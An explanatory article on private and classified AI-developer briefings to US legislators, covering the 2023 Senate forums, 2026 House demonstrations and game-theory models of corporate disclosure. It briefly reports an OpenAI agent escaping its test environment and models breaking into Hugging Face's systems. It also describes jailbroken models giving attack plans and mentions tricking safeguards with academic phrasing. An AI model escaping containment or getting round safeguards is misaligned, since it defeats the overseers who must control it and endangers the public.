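# Classified and confidential briefings from AI developers to legislators

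## What these briefings are and how they began

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) privately brief legislators about models they have not yet released. A few of these sessions cover classified information and take place in a guarded room. Most are ordinary closed meetings that leave no public record. The company explains, and the legislators listen and usually ask questions, but nobody votes or makes a decision.

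A legislature that wants to regulate AI must write rules for systems whose newest versions only their developers have seen. These versions can have *unreleased capabilities*, which are things a model can do that the public cannot yet observe because the developer has not released the model or offers it only to selected users. This creates an *information asymmetry*, in which one side knows facts that matter to a decision and that the other side cannot observe.

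In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, anonymously told the news site Axios that recent advances had raised doubts about whether the companies could safely release future models. The public could not try the models they described. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona responded by calling for "independent examiners in these companies, now", according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont also responded, asking Congress to pause advanced AI development.

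### Congress and its committees

The US Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and does much of its work in committees. A committee is a panel of members from both parties that covers a subject such as commerce, the courts or intelligence. It gathers information, questions officials and companies, and amends bills before the full chamber votes on them.

The chair, who comes from the majority party, decides which hearings to hold and which bills to take up. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) explains that chairs have broad latitude in how they run hearings. The ranking member leads the minority party's members on the committee and can press a witness hard, but does not control the agenda. Unelected committee staff read the documents, draft questions and legislative text, and assemble the briefing books members use to prepare.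 Each member also has a personal office with its own advisers. Meeting with the right staff member can therefore matter as much to a company as meeting with a senator.

### Where legislators and companies meet

Public hearings leave the fullest record. Anyone, including reporters, may watch, and the chair may put witnesses under oath. In a guide to Senate hearings, the Congressional Research Service (2010) lists a recording or transcript, available to the public soon afterwards, among a committee's preparations. Under both chambers' rules, a hearing stays open unless the committee closes it on specified grounds. According to the U.S. Senate's website, this happens rarely, and usually for national security.

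A closed committee briefing is limited to the committee's members, their staff and anyone the chair invites. If a Senate committee formally meets behind closed doors, its rules still require a transcript or recording unless a majority votes to do without one. But many briefings are not formal meetings, and the only record of those may be attendees' notes. Attendance can also be informal. In a training sheet for congressional staff, the watchdog group POGO advises them to seek invitations to briefings that company representatives give to other committees' staff, adding that the briefers may object but don't make the rules.

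A *classified briefing* covers information that the government has formally marked secret. It is held in a *secured room*, or SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), which the government has built and accredited for discussing its most closely held information. Only people authorised to hear the material may enter, and any record of the session is also secret. Only the government can classify information, so a company cannot make its commercial secrets classified by calling them sensitive.

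One-to-one meetings require only an appointment. A company's chief executive visits a member, often with an aide or two present, and the only lasting record may be a calendar entry. POGO warns staff that companies facing possible investigation may book such meetings to discuss their own needs, and suggests that staff give the member questions to ask or attend themselves. In July 2026, days after an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*).

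At an off-the-record demonstration, a company runs a model in front of invited legislators or staff, who agree not to report what they see. Watching the model work gives them better evidence than a description would. But the company picks the guests and the tasks, and usually nobody keeps a record that would let an outsider repeat the exercise.

A *confidential briefing* is an unclassified, closed session that the participants keep private by agreement or custom. It can be a committee briefing, a one-to-one meeting or an off-the-record demonstration.

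### The executive branch and the legislature

Briefing the White House is separate from briefing Congress. The executive branch, meaning the president, the departments and their agencies, carries out the laws. Congress writes them, approves spending and supervises the executive. In many parliamentary systems, ministers sit in the legislature and answer questions there, but the US Constitution forbids members of Congress to hold executive office. What a company tells an executive official therefore reaches legislators only if someone passes it on or Congress manages to get it.

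The executive branch holds much of the government's direct knowledge of unreleased models. *AI safety institutes*, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Their work includes *pre-release testing*, in which a government body or outside evaluator examines a model before the public can use it. The American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for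 AI safety* (2026). Those reports would go to the executive branch rather than to Congress.

Legislators spent much of 2026 asking the executive branch what it had arranged with the AI industry. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that in August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". In October, two Democratic senators wrote to administration officials about the industry's influence on an AI framework that the White House had still not published, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

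### The Senate briefings of summer 2023

Organised AI briefings for the whole Senate began on 13 June 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, arranged them with two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich. No single committee was responsible for AI, which was one reason to brief all the senators together. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech on the Senate floor that day, Schumer (2023) argued that elected representatives must not "be in the dark about how AI works".

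The first speaker was an academic, Antonio Torralba of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His audience called the session "AI 101", according to the Washington Examiner's *‘AI 101’ briefing draws strong interest from senators*.

The second briefing, on 11 July, was the first classified one on AI for all senators. Schumer wrote in a letter published by Senate Democrats (2023) that its subject was the government's use of AI for national security and what America's adversaries were doing with the technology. Senators met in a secured room at the Capitol. The speakers were government officials. Reuters' *US senators to get classified White House AI briefing Tuesday* named four of them in advance: Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence; Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary; Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser; and Trey Whitworth, who ran the agency that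 analyses satellite imagery.

Rounds counted 59 senators in the room and told Fox News (2023) that the session "woke them up" to how deeply the armed forces already relied on AI. Tim Kaine of Virginia said he now understood American and Chinese capabilities in more detail but was not more worried. Chris Coons of Delaware told The Hill after the session that he was "more concerned than ever" (*Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing*). Markwayne Mullin of Oklahoma described the session as a broad introduction. Marco Rubio of Florida, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, said he did not yet know enough about AI to understand what Congress would be regulating.

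These remarks are poor evidence of what the officials said. Kaine and Coons heard the same presentation but reported opposite effects on their level of concern, and no outsider can check either account against a transcript. The remarks do suggest that the session introduced many senators to the subject and did not settle what to regulate.

Federal researchers and research managers gave the third briefing, on 26 July, about where AI was heading. Schumer named speakers from Argonne National Laboratory, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut took from it a message about the benefits of AI and "overwhelmingly the need to invest", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer’s third briefing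 on AI* (2023). The agencies represented that day fund or carry out research, so speakers from outside the industry can have interests too.

### The AI Insight Forums

Company heads joined the series in the autumn. Schumer thought the usual committee hearings could not keep up with the technology, and he convened nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. The four organisers, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, counted more than 150 expert participants. They wanted an "unvarnished discussion" in which experts could challenge one another while senators moderated.

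The first forum, on 13 September, brought in Altman, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of Tesla and X, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jack Clark of Anthropic, together with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Schumer's office invited all 100 senators and closed the forum to the public. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* that each participant had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choosing. Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* reports that more than 65 senators came but could not ask questions, and estimates that around 60 per cent of the participants were public figures from well-known technology companies.

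The public learned about the discussion in fragments. One attendee, who stayed anonymous because of the forum's rules, told Jalonick and O'Brien that Musk and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt had raised risks to human existence, that the head of IBM had opposed licensing AI models, and that independent assessment of AI systems had broad support. Spokespeople for Meta and Google handed out copies of what Zuckerberg and Pichai had said, so the most exact record of their remarks came from their own companies. The number of speakers is also unclear. The Hill's *Tech CEOs, senators talk risks of AI, need for ‘safeguards’* (2023) described a panel of 22, while the Working Group later listed 31 participants, several of them colleagues from the same organisation.

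Senators mostly praised the event as educational. Angus King of Maine called it "Schumer University". Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming had expected little but said she learned a lot. Debbie Stabenow of Michigan, who knew about self-driving cars from her state's industry, told The Hill that she still could not explain what the Senate was looking at. Schumer said everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. Senators learned little from this, because the companies disagreed about what that role should be.

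Two senators objected to meeting behind closed doors. Josh Hawley of Missouri refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech" and asked why Congress would take advice from monopolists and then exclude the public. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts attended but called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making laws.

Far fewer senators attended the later forums. Miller recorded only two besides the hosts at any part of the eighth, on catastrophic risk, and five at the ninth, on national security. More congressional staff than usual came to the eighth. At that forum, Schumer asked the 17 participants, including OpenAI's Aleksander Mądry and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, to estimate the probability that AI would end in disaster. Stuart Russell, a participant and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said afterwards that those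 who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. The Senate has published no tally against which to check his impression.

The Working Group left more of a record than most private briefings do. Its closing policy roadmap lists the participants and links to their written statements, although for the first forum it gives only names. The group also urged the executive branch to tell Congress about its AI work "in a timely fashion and on an ongoing basis", but this request had no legal force.

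Published accounts of the 2023 sessions describe introductions to the technology and arguments about policy, but do not mention any company showing senators results from an unreleased model. By July 2026, however, Altman was planning to brief both the administration and lawmakers on OpenAI's next generation of models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026).

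Legislators can also hear from people outside the companies. In September 2026 Sanders arranged a private, bipartisan, hour-long briefing for senators with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). Cotra had investigated how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She did not represent a company with an interest in the outcome, but she had pieced the events together afterwards.

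### Early warning or private tuition

Supporters of company briefings can argue that they give legislators early warning. Developers know an unreleased model best, and they can tell legislators about it months before everyone else finds out. Otherwise, legislators could get such early warning only from a government tester or a leaker. In a closed briefing, an executive may also disclose facts they would withhold from a public hearing, such as a weakness that attackers could exploit.

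Critics base their objection on the same monopoly on knowledge. A company that alone holds the facts can practise *selective disclosure*, sharing only the facts that will have the effect it wants on the listener. It can mislead this way without saying anything false, and in a private meeting there may be no rival expert to notice what it left out. The company then teaches its own regulator with no outsiders watching. The danger is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry's influence leads to policy that serves it at the public's expense.

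Some participants in the eighth forum discussed the theory that companies such as OpenAI stress the dangers of AI to win rules that would keep competitors out. Miller reported that others quickly rejected it. The theory still matters for judging any briefing, because it means that a company can capture legislators with alarming messages as well as reassuring ones.

If the briefings work as early warning, they should give legislators facts that later prove correct, in time to act on them. Under capture, what the company leaves out would tend to favour it, and the resulting laws would shift towards what it wanted. One meeting can do both, when a company warns accurately about one danger and keeps quiet about another.

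## How a briefing is arranged and what is shown

Before a briefing, someone has to propose the meeting, choose the guests and decide what to show. Reporters have followed these steps at the House Homeland Security Committee, which held several closed sessions on AI in the first half of 2026. The committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and the operators of essential services defend their computers.

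### Who asks and who is invited

AI companies often volunteer briefings. An Anthropic spokesperson said in April 2026 that the company regularly briefs congressional staff on what its models can do and what this means for national security, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it would open a Washington office called The Workshop, where policymakers and other visitors could learn to use its tools and sometimes preview new ones. The company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called the technology "our best lobbyist", according to Albergotti (2025) in *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals*.

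Committees also request briefings. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, has hosted a series of private roundtables with technology executives. Members of the minority party can request a session too, but they need the chair or the company to agree.

Outsiders often cannot tell who initiated a briefing. A committee aide described two company briefings in April 2026 as "proactive engagement with these companies", which could mean that the committee invited the companies or that the companies offered. This matters because a company that offers a briefing also chooses when to do so. At the time, both companies were working to get federal agencies access to the models they described.

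Some meetings include only one party. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to discuss AI policy behind closed doors with the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee (Rabello, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Meeting Senate Banking GOP on Tuesday*). Amodei, who had campaigned for tighter export controls on sensitive technology, would not have faced questions from the committee's Democrats at that meeting.

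The House Homeland Security Committee held a closed, bipartisan meeting with Jack Clark of Anthropic earlier in 2026, people familiar with it told Axios' *AI+ Government*. It covered export controls and the copying of American models, mostly through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic had a commercial interest in both subjects, since copying helps its Chinese competitors and export controls can slow them down. The committee had its own interest in copying. In April, Garbarino and the chair of the House's China committee opened a joint investigation into Chinese AI models and distillation, beginning with letters to the software company Anysphere and to Airbnb, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

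### Classified briefings for staff

On 23 April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee's staff in two separate classified sessions. Each company had a new model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. OpenAI had chosen to release GPT-5.4-Cyber with different levels of access for different users.

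The aide told Axios that the sessions covered recent advances in the companies' models and what these meant for the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. They also touched on a memo in which the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. OpenAI said it had held several briefings with House and Senate committees that week, and one with the White House.

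Nobody has said publicly which classified facts, if any, came up. A company can also use a session in a secured room to describe its own product. Outsiders can therefore learn from the word "classified" how the committee handled the session, but very little about how revealing it was.

The audience was staff, who would have to pass what they heard on to the members they work for. Garbarino said afterwards that meetings like these alerted the committee to risks and kept Congress "asking the right questions". The companies were also supplying much of the information the committee would use to decide what to ask.

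### The Mythos demonstration

Members of the committee saw a live demonstration of Mythos at a closed briefing on 13 May. Two Anthropic employees led it: Logan Graham, from the team that tests the company's most advanced models for dangerous abilities, and Josh Tilstra, who works on national security policy. An aide who attended said members saw how the model could "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities" (flaws that an attacker could use to break in) (CyberScoop, *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*). The aide also said it was one of the first live demonstrations given to Congress (Government Executive, *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*).

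Several of the members best placed to follow up were absent. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the committee's senior Democrat, could not attend. Andy Ogles of Tennessee, the Republican who chairs its cybersecurity subcommittee, had a scheduling conflict. Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the senior Democrat on that subcommittee, had other commitments, and her office said staff would give her a rundown. Staff could tell her what the model did, but she could not ask Graham to try it on different software.

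Committee Democrats also asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, which could have covered what government agencies had learned from using the model. The two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had already heard about Mythos from the general who runs the National Security Agency (NSA), so a few legislators had a source other than the company.

Much of the conversation on 13 May went beyond hacking. A second attendee told CyberScoop that members of both parties wanted to keep America's advantage in AI, "which basically came down to preserving our edge on compute power". *Compute* is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies need to train and run models. Members discussed keeping advanced chips out of China, the week President Trump was meeting Xi Jinping. They also discussed safeguards and what models capable of hacking would mean for local governments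 and water systems with little money for security.

Members also asked whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was affecting the use of the company's models elsewhere in government. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it resisted pressure to let the military use its Claude model in ways the company opposed, and the two sides were in a legal fight over the label. CISA reportedly lacked full access to Mythos, although the NSA had it and the Pentagon said it was using the model to find vulnerabilities despite having blacklisted the company.

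CyberScoop and Government Executive both describe these as the members' questions, so Anthropic may not have raised the dispute. Anthropic still benefited from the setting, because members discussed whether the government should be using its product at the same briefing where they watched it work.

The aide said in a statement afterwards that the demonstration had "reinforced the urgency" of getting the most advanced American models to federal agencies, so that the agencies could find and fix flaws before criminals or foreign governments exploited them. This conclusion is reasonable if Mythos works as it did in the demonstration. It would also suit a company seeking government customers.

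The public knows about the 13 May discussion with Anthropic only through two anonymous attendees, who did not say which members asked which questions. A House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable four weeks earlier is much better documented. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, records that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", and that Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI firms. It also gives several of the panellists' answers. Voters can hold members to what they asked at the roundtable, but not to what they asked Anthropic.

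Ogles had told reporters that he planned a public hearing related to Mythos, and on 4 June his subcommittee held one on how advanced models, AI agents and coding tools were changing cybersecurity. Pillsbury's *Unpacking the House Homeland Security Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing* summarises the session. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), witnesses said that AI could strengthen American defences but had made sophisticated attacks easier, raised concerns about Chinese efforts to copy American technology, and called for better basic security at state and local level. Most of these subjects had already come up in the closed sessions, and people watching the hearing could not know how far a private demonstration three weeks earlier had shaped the members' questions.

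### OpenAI's preview of January 2025

OpenAI's event of 30 January 2025 allows a more direct comparison, because within days the company released what it had shown. OpenAI (2025) announced the event on 13 January, at the end of a set of policy proposals that included more data centres and power plants, and national rules in place of "a patchwork of state-by-state regulations". It said the event would "preview the state of AI advancement" and show how it could drive economic growth.

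Press reports then raised expectations. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* reported that a leading company, possibly OpenAI, would soon announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents" able to do complex human tasks, and that Altman had scheduled a closed briefing for government officials. An *agent* is an AI system that uses other software to carry out a task in many steps. One example was an agent that could design, test and deliver new payment software from a single request. Anonymous sources called the advance significant, and OpenAI employees had reportedly told friends they were "jazzed and spooked". The article also warned that AI investors had reasons to exaggerate small advances.

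A day later Altman told the public to cut its expectations "100x" (Fortune, 2025). He denied online rumours that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task that a person can, but promised "cool stuff". Officials who had followed the news would have arrived with two very different ideas of what they were about to see.

The guests included members of Congress, their staff and representatives of the Trump administration. Senator Mike Rounds, one of the organisers of the 2023 Senate briefings, and the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, both attended. This was the first time OpenAI had previewed new technology for American officials before releasing it, according to Axios' *AI+* (2025). Policy experts and journalists also attended the off-the-record demonstration, Axios (2025) reported.

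OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, showed a tool called deep research, which searches the internet and writes a report with citations. He asked it to help an imaginary Senate aide prepare for a hearing on Albert Einstein's nomination as energy secretary. The tool reported on Einstein's background and personality and suggested five questions for a senator to ask. Weil said it could do in five to 30 minutes what might take a person 30 minutes to 30 days, according to a New York Times report carried by the Deccan Herald.

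Altman used the occasion to argue for investment. Days earlier DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had alarmed investors with a model that rivalled American ones and, it said, cost far less to build. Altman said this made it "a really good thing" to press ahead with Stargate, a $100 billion infrastructure venture between OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. More capable products would need "much more compute", he said, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Urges US to Support AI Investment After DeepSeek* (2025). OpenAI also announced a deal to put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers from two other national laboratories could also use them.

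The next day OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper model designed for reasoning. On 2 February, three days after the event, it demonstrated its deep research tool on YouTube and opened it to subscribers paying $200 a month.

The guests saw deep research three days before the public did. Weil may also have shown other features that came out later in the quarter, but three days is far too short to hold a hearing or draft a bill. By the Sunday, paying customers could give the tool their own questions for as long as they liked, which the guests had not been able to do.

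OpenAI also gave more useful facts at the public launch. It said that deep research had answered 26.6 per cent of questions correctly on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge. An earlier ChatGPT model had scored 3.3 per cent and o3-mini 13 per cent, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). This was a large improvement, but the tool still got nearly three quarters of the questions wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that it could struggle to tell reliable information from rumour and often failed to show when it was unsure. A senator reading a polished report on Einstein would have had trouble spotting either weakness.

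Deep research impressed people who tried it independently. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* called it "impressively competent" in early tests, but found that Operator, an agent OpenAI had released shortly before, struggled with basic tasks. The "super-agents" story was partly right, and one of its unnamed insiders had mentioned "deep research" as the coming advance. But writing research reports is far short of building and delivering a working payment system.

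One guest, Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, wrote afterwards that the preview was unimpressive and that other companies seemed to have shown similar technology already. Cass could make that comparison because he followed the field, but a legislator who did not would have found it harder to tell whether a capability was new. There was also no rival company speaking at the event. The guests mainly got an early first impression, along with Altman's case for more infrastructure.

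### A demonstration by outside researchers

On 22 April 2026, the day before the two companies briefed its staff, the House Homeland Security Committee helped host a demonstration open to all House members. It was led by Sam Hunter and Joel Elson, researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that is part of the Department of Homeland Security's research network. They showed "jailbroken" models, which will answer dangerous requests because someone has bypassed or removed their safeguards.

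The centre's research distinguished "censored" models, such as Claude or ChatGPT, which have safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests, from "abliterated" models, in which someone has switched off the mechanism that produces refusals. The researchers had asked one of each for a plan to attack that summer's celebrations of America's 250th anniversary and hurt as many people as possible. The censored model refused, while the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions, according to a Politico report reproduced in the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026).

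Members and NCITE's students typed in requests about attacks, explosives and other violence, according to Battafarano's *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks*. Garbarino asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and said that it "spit out an answer in under three seconds", with suggestions about where to look. Gabe Evans of Colorado said that models without safeguards had answered questions such as how to make a nuclear bomb. August Pfluger of Texas called what he had seen "very scary" and said guardrails were needed. Ogles, who would miss the Mythos briefing three weeks later, was struck by how much of the technology was "readily off-the-shelf". The session was bipartisan, but all four of these members are Republicans.

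This was better evidence than a company's prepared example in one important way, because members chose some of the requests. The presenters also had no model to sell, though a centre that studies terrorist uses of technology benefits when Congress worries about those uses. NCITE gave reporters some of its research during the briefing, so the public learned more about its method than about Anthropic's demonstration in May.

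The organisers concealed the names of the models, which came from both American and foreign developers. This avoided advertising dangerous tools, but it also stopped outsiders from repeating the tests and left unclear how far the results applied to any particular company. Switching off a model's refusals in this way generally requires a copy of the model, and people can download some models but not Claude or ChatGPT. Users of those two have to trick the safeguards instead, for example by hiding a forbidden request in dense academic language. Members who saw an altered model describe an attack therefore did not learn how easily someone could get the same answer from ChatGPT.

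Evans reported that the models answered a question about nuclear weapons. A quick, confident answer can be frightening and still be wrong, and few members of Congress could check whether the instructions would work. To measure how much danger the model adds, a researcher would have to compare people using it with people who have only a search engine and a library.

### What a live demonstration can establish

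A live demonstration can prove that something is possible. If Mythos finds a real flaw in real software while members watch, they no longer have to take Anthropic's word that it can. Showing even one success is valuable when the capability is dangerous, because an attacker may need only one. The proof depends on the task being what it appears to be, so the audience has to know, for instance, that the flaw was genuine and that nobody had given the model the answer beforehand.

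A live demonstration does not show how often the model succeeds. Suppose a model can break into 5 per cent of the programs its developer gives it. If the developer tries 45 programs before the meeting, the chance that the model breaks into at least one is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90 per cent. The developer can then bring that program to Congress, where members will see a real success but not the earlier failures.

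Letting the audience choose the task removes this problem, but one success is still weak evidence of reliability. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, it rules out only success rates below 5 per cent. Twenty successes in twenty independent trials would rule out rates below about 86 per cent. Legislators do not have time to watch twenty trials, so a company that wants to show reliability has to bring test results as well as a model.

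Cost matters for the same reason. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. At $1,000 an attempt and a 5 per cent success rate, that is $20,000. A foreign intelligence service would readily pay that to get into an important network, but a small water company might not be able to afford it to check its own systems. At $1 an attempt and the same success rate, a success would cost $20 on average, which almost anyone could afford. OpenAI limited subscribers to 100 deep research requests a month because each used so much computing power, but nobody could have seen that constraint by watching the system produce one report.

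The result also depends on which safeguards are running. Anthropic employees operated Mythos on 13 May, and a company's staff may have permissions that a customer would not. Their demonstration could show what the model could do, but not what a criminal with a stolen account would get from it. The articles in CyberScoop and Government Executive do not include how many attempts the model needed, what they cost or which safeguards were on, though Anthropic may have told the members this at the briefing.

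Test scores can answer some of these questions, but they need checking too. When OpenAI introduced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored below 2 per cent. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the test's development and had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, said its contract had barred it from disclosing the funding until the day OpenAI presented o3. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, and it held back a separate set of problems to test the model itself. The score may well have been accurate, but nobody could judge that from the number alone. In the month that Altman's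 guests gathered in Washington, critics were still pressing OpenAI about its access to the problems.

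## What a company tells and what it leaves out

In a closed briefing, legislators usually hear only what the company has chosen to tell them. They can still learn from it if they know what the company wants and what else it could have shown. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied a simplified version of this problem, in which a speaker knows something, a listener must act on it, and the two want different things. Their theories leave out most of what happens in a real meeting, but they help explain when legislators should believe a company and what they can infer from its silence.

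### Claims that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) is the standard account of talk that the listener cannot verify. To apply it here, suppose that an AI model's safety lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and that legislators initially consider every value equally likely. The company knows the true value and can say anything without penalty, and legislators cannot check what it says. Legislators will write rules to match their best estimate of the value. The company wants that estimate to be higher than the truth by *b*, its bias, and both sides know how large *b* is.

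If *b* is 0.1, the company cannot credibly report an exact number. If legislators took its reports at face value, a company whose model was at 0.5 would report 0.6. Legislators who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the company would report 0.7, and before long the numbers would be meaningless.

Vaguer statements can survive. Let the company say "fairly unsafe" when the true value is below some cutoff *c*, and "fairly safe" when it is above. Legislators who hear "fairly unsafe" estimate the middle of the lower range, *c*/2. Those who hear "fairly safe" estimate the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. A company exactly at the cutoff must like both estimates equally, so the estimate it would prefer, *c* + *b*, has to lie halfway between them:

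*c* + *b* = (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the two estimates are 0.15 and 0.65. A company whose model is at 0.2 would like legislators to believe it is at 0.3. Because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the company admits that the model is fairly unsafe. Exaggerating would lead legislators to estimate 0.65, which is higher than the company wants.

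A company can credibly send three different messages only if its bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083, so at 0.1 it can send at most two. At 0.25 the cutoff falls to zero. At that bias or higher, no statement is informative, and legislators should keep their original estimate.

Even two vague messages cut the typical (root-mean-square) error in the legislators' estimate from 0.29 to 0.18. Legislators learn more when a company admits a problem than when it reassures them, because "fairly unsafe" narrows the possibilities to a range 0.3 wide, while "fairly safe" leaves a range of 0.7.

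Companies can face penalties for misleading Congress, and a company that will brief the same committee next year has a reputation to protect. These pressures discourage lies, but they do much less to prevent vagueness, because a company can call a model "fairly safe" without saying anything false.

### Evidence that a company can hold back

Companies also bring evidence that they can withhold but would find hard to fake, such as a test result with the data behind it. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that withholding such evidence can hurt the party that holds it.

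Suppose a safety test gives a score from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. The company wants legislators to think its score is as high as possible, and they know it has one. If legislators assumed a silent company had the average score, 0.5, every company with a higher score would reveal it. Only scores below 0.5 would remain hidden, and their average is 0.25. Companies above 0.25 would then reveal their scores too, which would lower the average among the silent ones to 0.125, and so on. In the end, every company reveals its score except one that scored 0, which gains nothing by revealing it.

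This depends on legislators knowing that the company has a result. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers what happens when they are unsure. A company without a score can't prove that it has none, so a company with a bad score can keep quiet and pass for one that never ran the test.

Call the lowest score the company is willing to show *t*. Legislators who hear nothing have to weigh two explanations:

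- The company has no score. This has probability 1 − *p*, and their best estimate of the score is then 0.5.
- The company has a score below *t* and is hiding it. This has probability *p·t*, and the average hidden score is *t*/2.

Their estimate after silence is the weighted average, [(1 − *p*)/2 + *p·t*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p·t*]. A company whose score is exactly *t* must do equally well by showing it or hiding it, so this estimate must equal *t*. Multiplying out gives

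*p·t*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0,

and the positive solution simplifies to *t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)). The share of silent companies that are hiding something comes to 1 − √(1 − *p*).

| Chance that the company has a score (*p*) | It hides scores below (*t*) | Share of silent companies that are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
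| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

A company can safely hide nearly every below-average score when legislators think it is unlikely to have run the test, because they then learn almost nothing from its silence. If they are 90 per cent sure that it ran the test, it hides only scores in the bottom quarter, and in about two-thirds of the cases where it says nothing, it is hiding such a score.

Legislators therefore benefit from knowing which tests a company has run, even before they see any results. A complete list sets *p* to 1 for every test on it and to 0 for every other test. This makes it harder for the company to stay quiet about a bad result, and legislators have no reason to suspect it of hiding results that do not exist.

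If legislators asked for a list of tests, a company could respond by testing less. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a rule forcing sellers to disclose their test results can discourage them from testing. A list would be most useful if legislators also expected certain tests, such as one for whether a model can escape from its test environment, and treated a missing one as a warning.

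### Seeming safe or seeming powerful

The calculations so far depend on legislators knowing the direction of the company's bias. With AI developers this is often unclear, because a developer can want to seem both safe and powerful in the same week. It wants to seem safe when it needs quick approval for a release or faces a lawsuit, and powerful when it is raising money, looking for government customers or arguing for more data centres.

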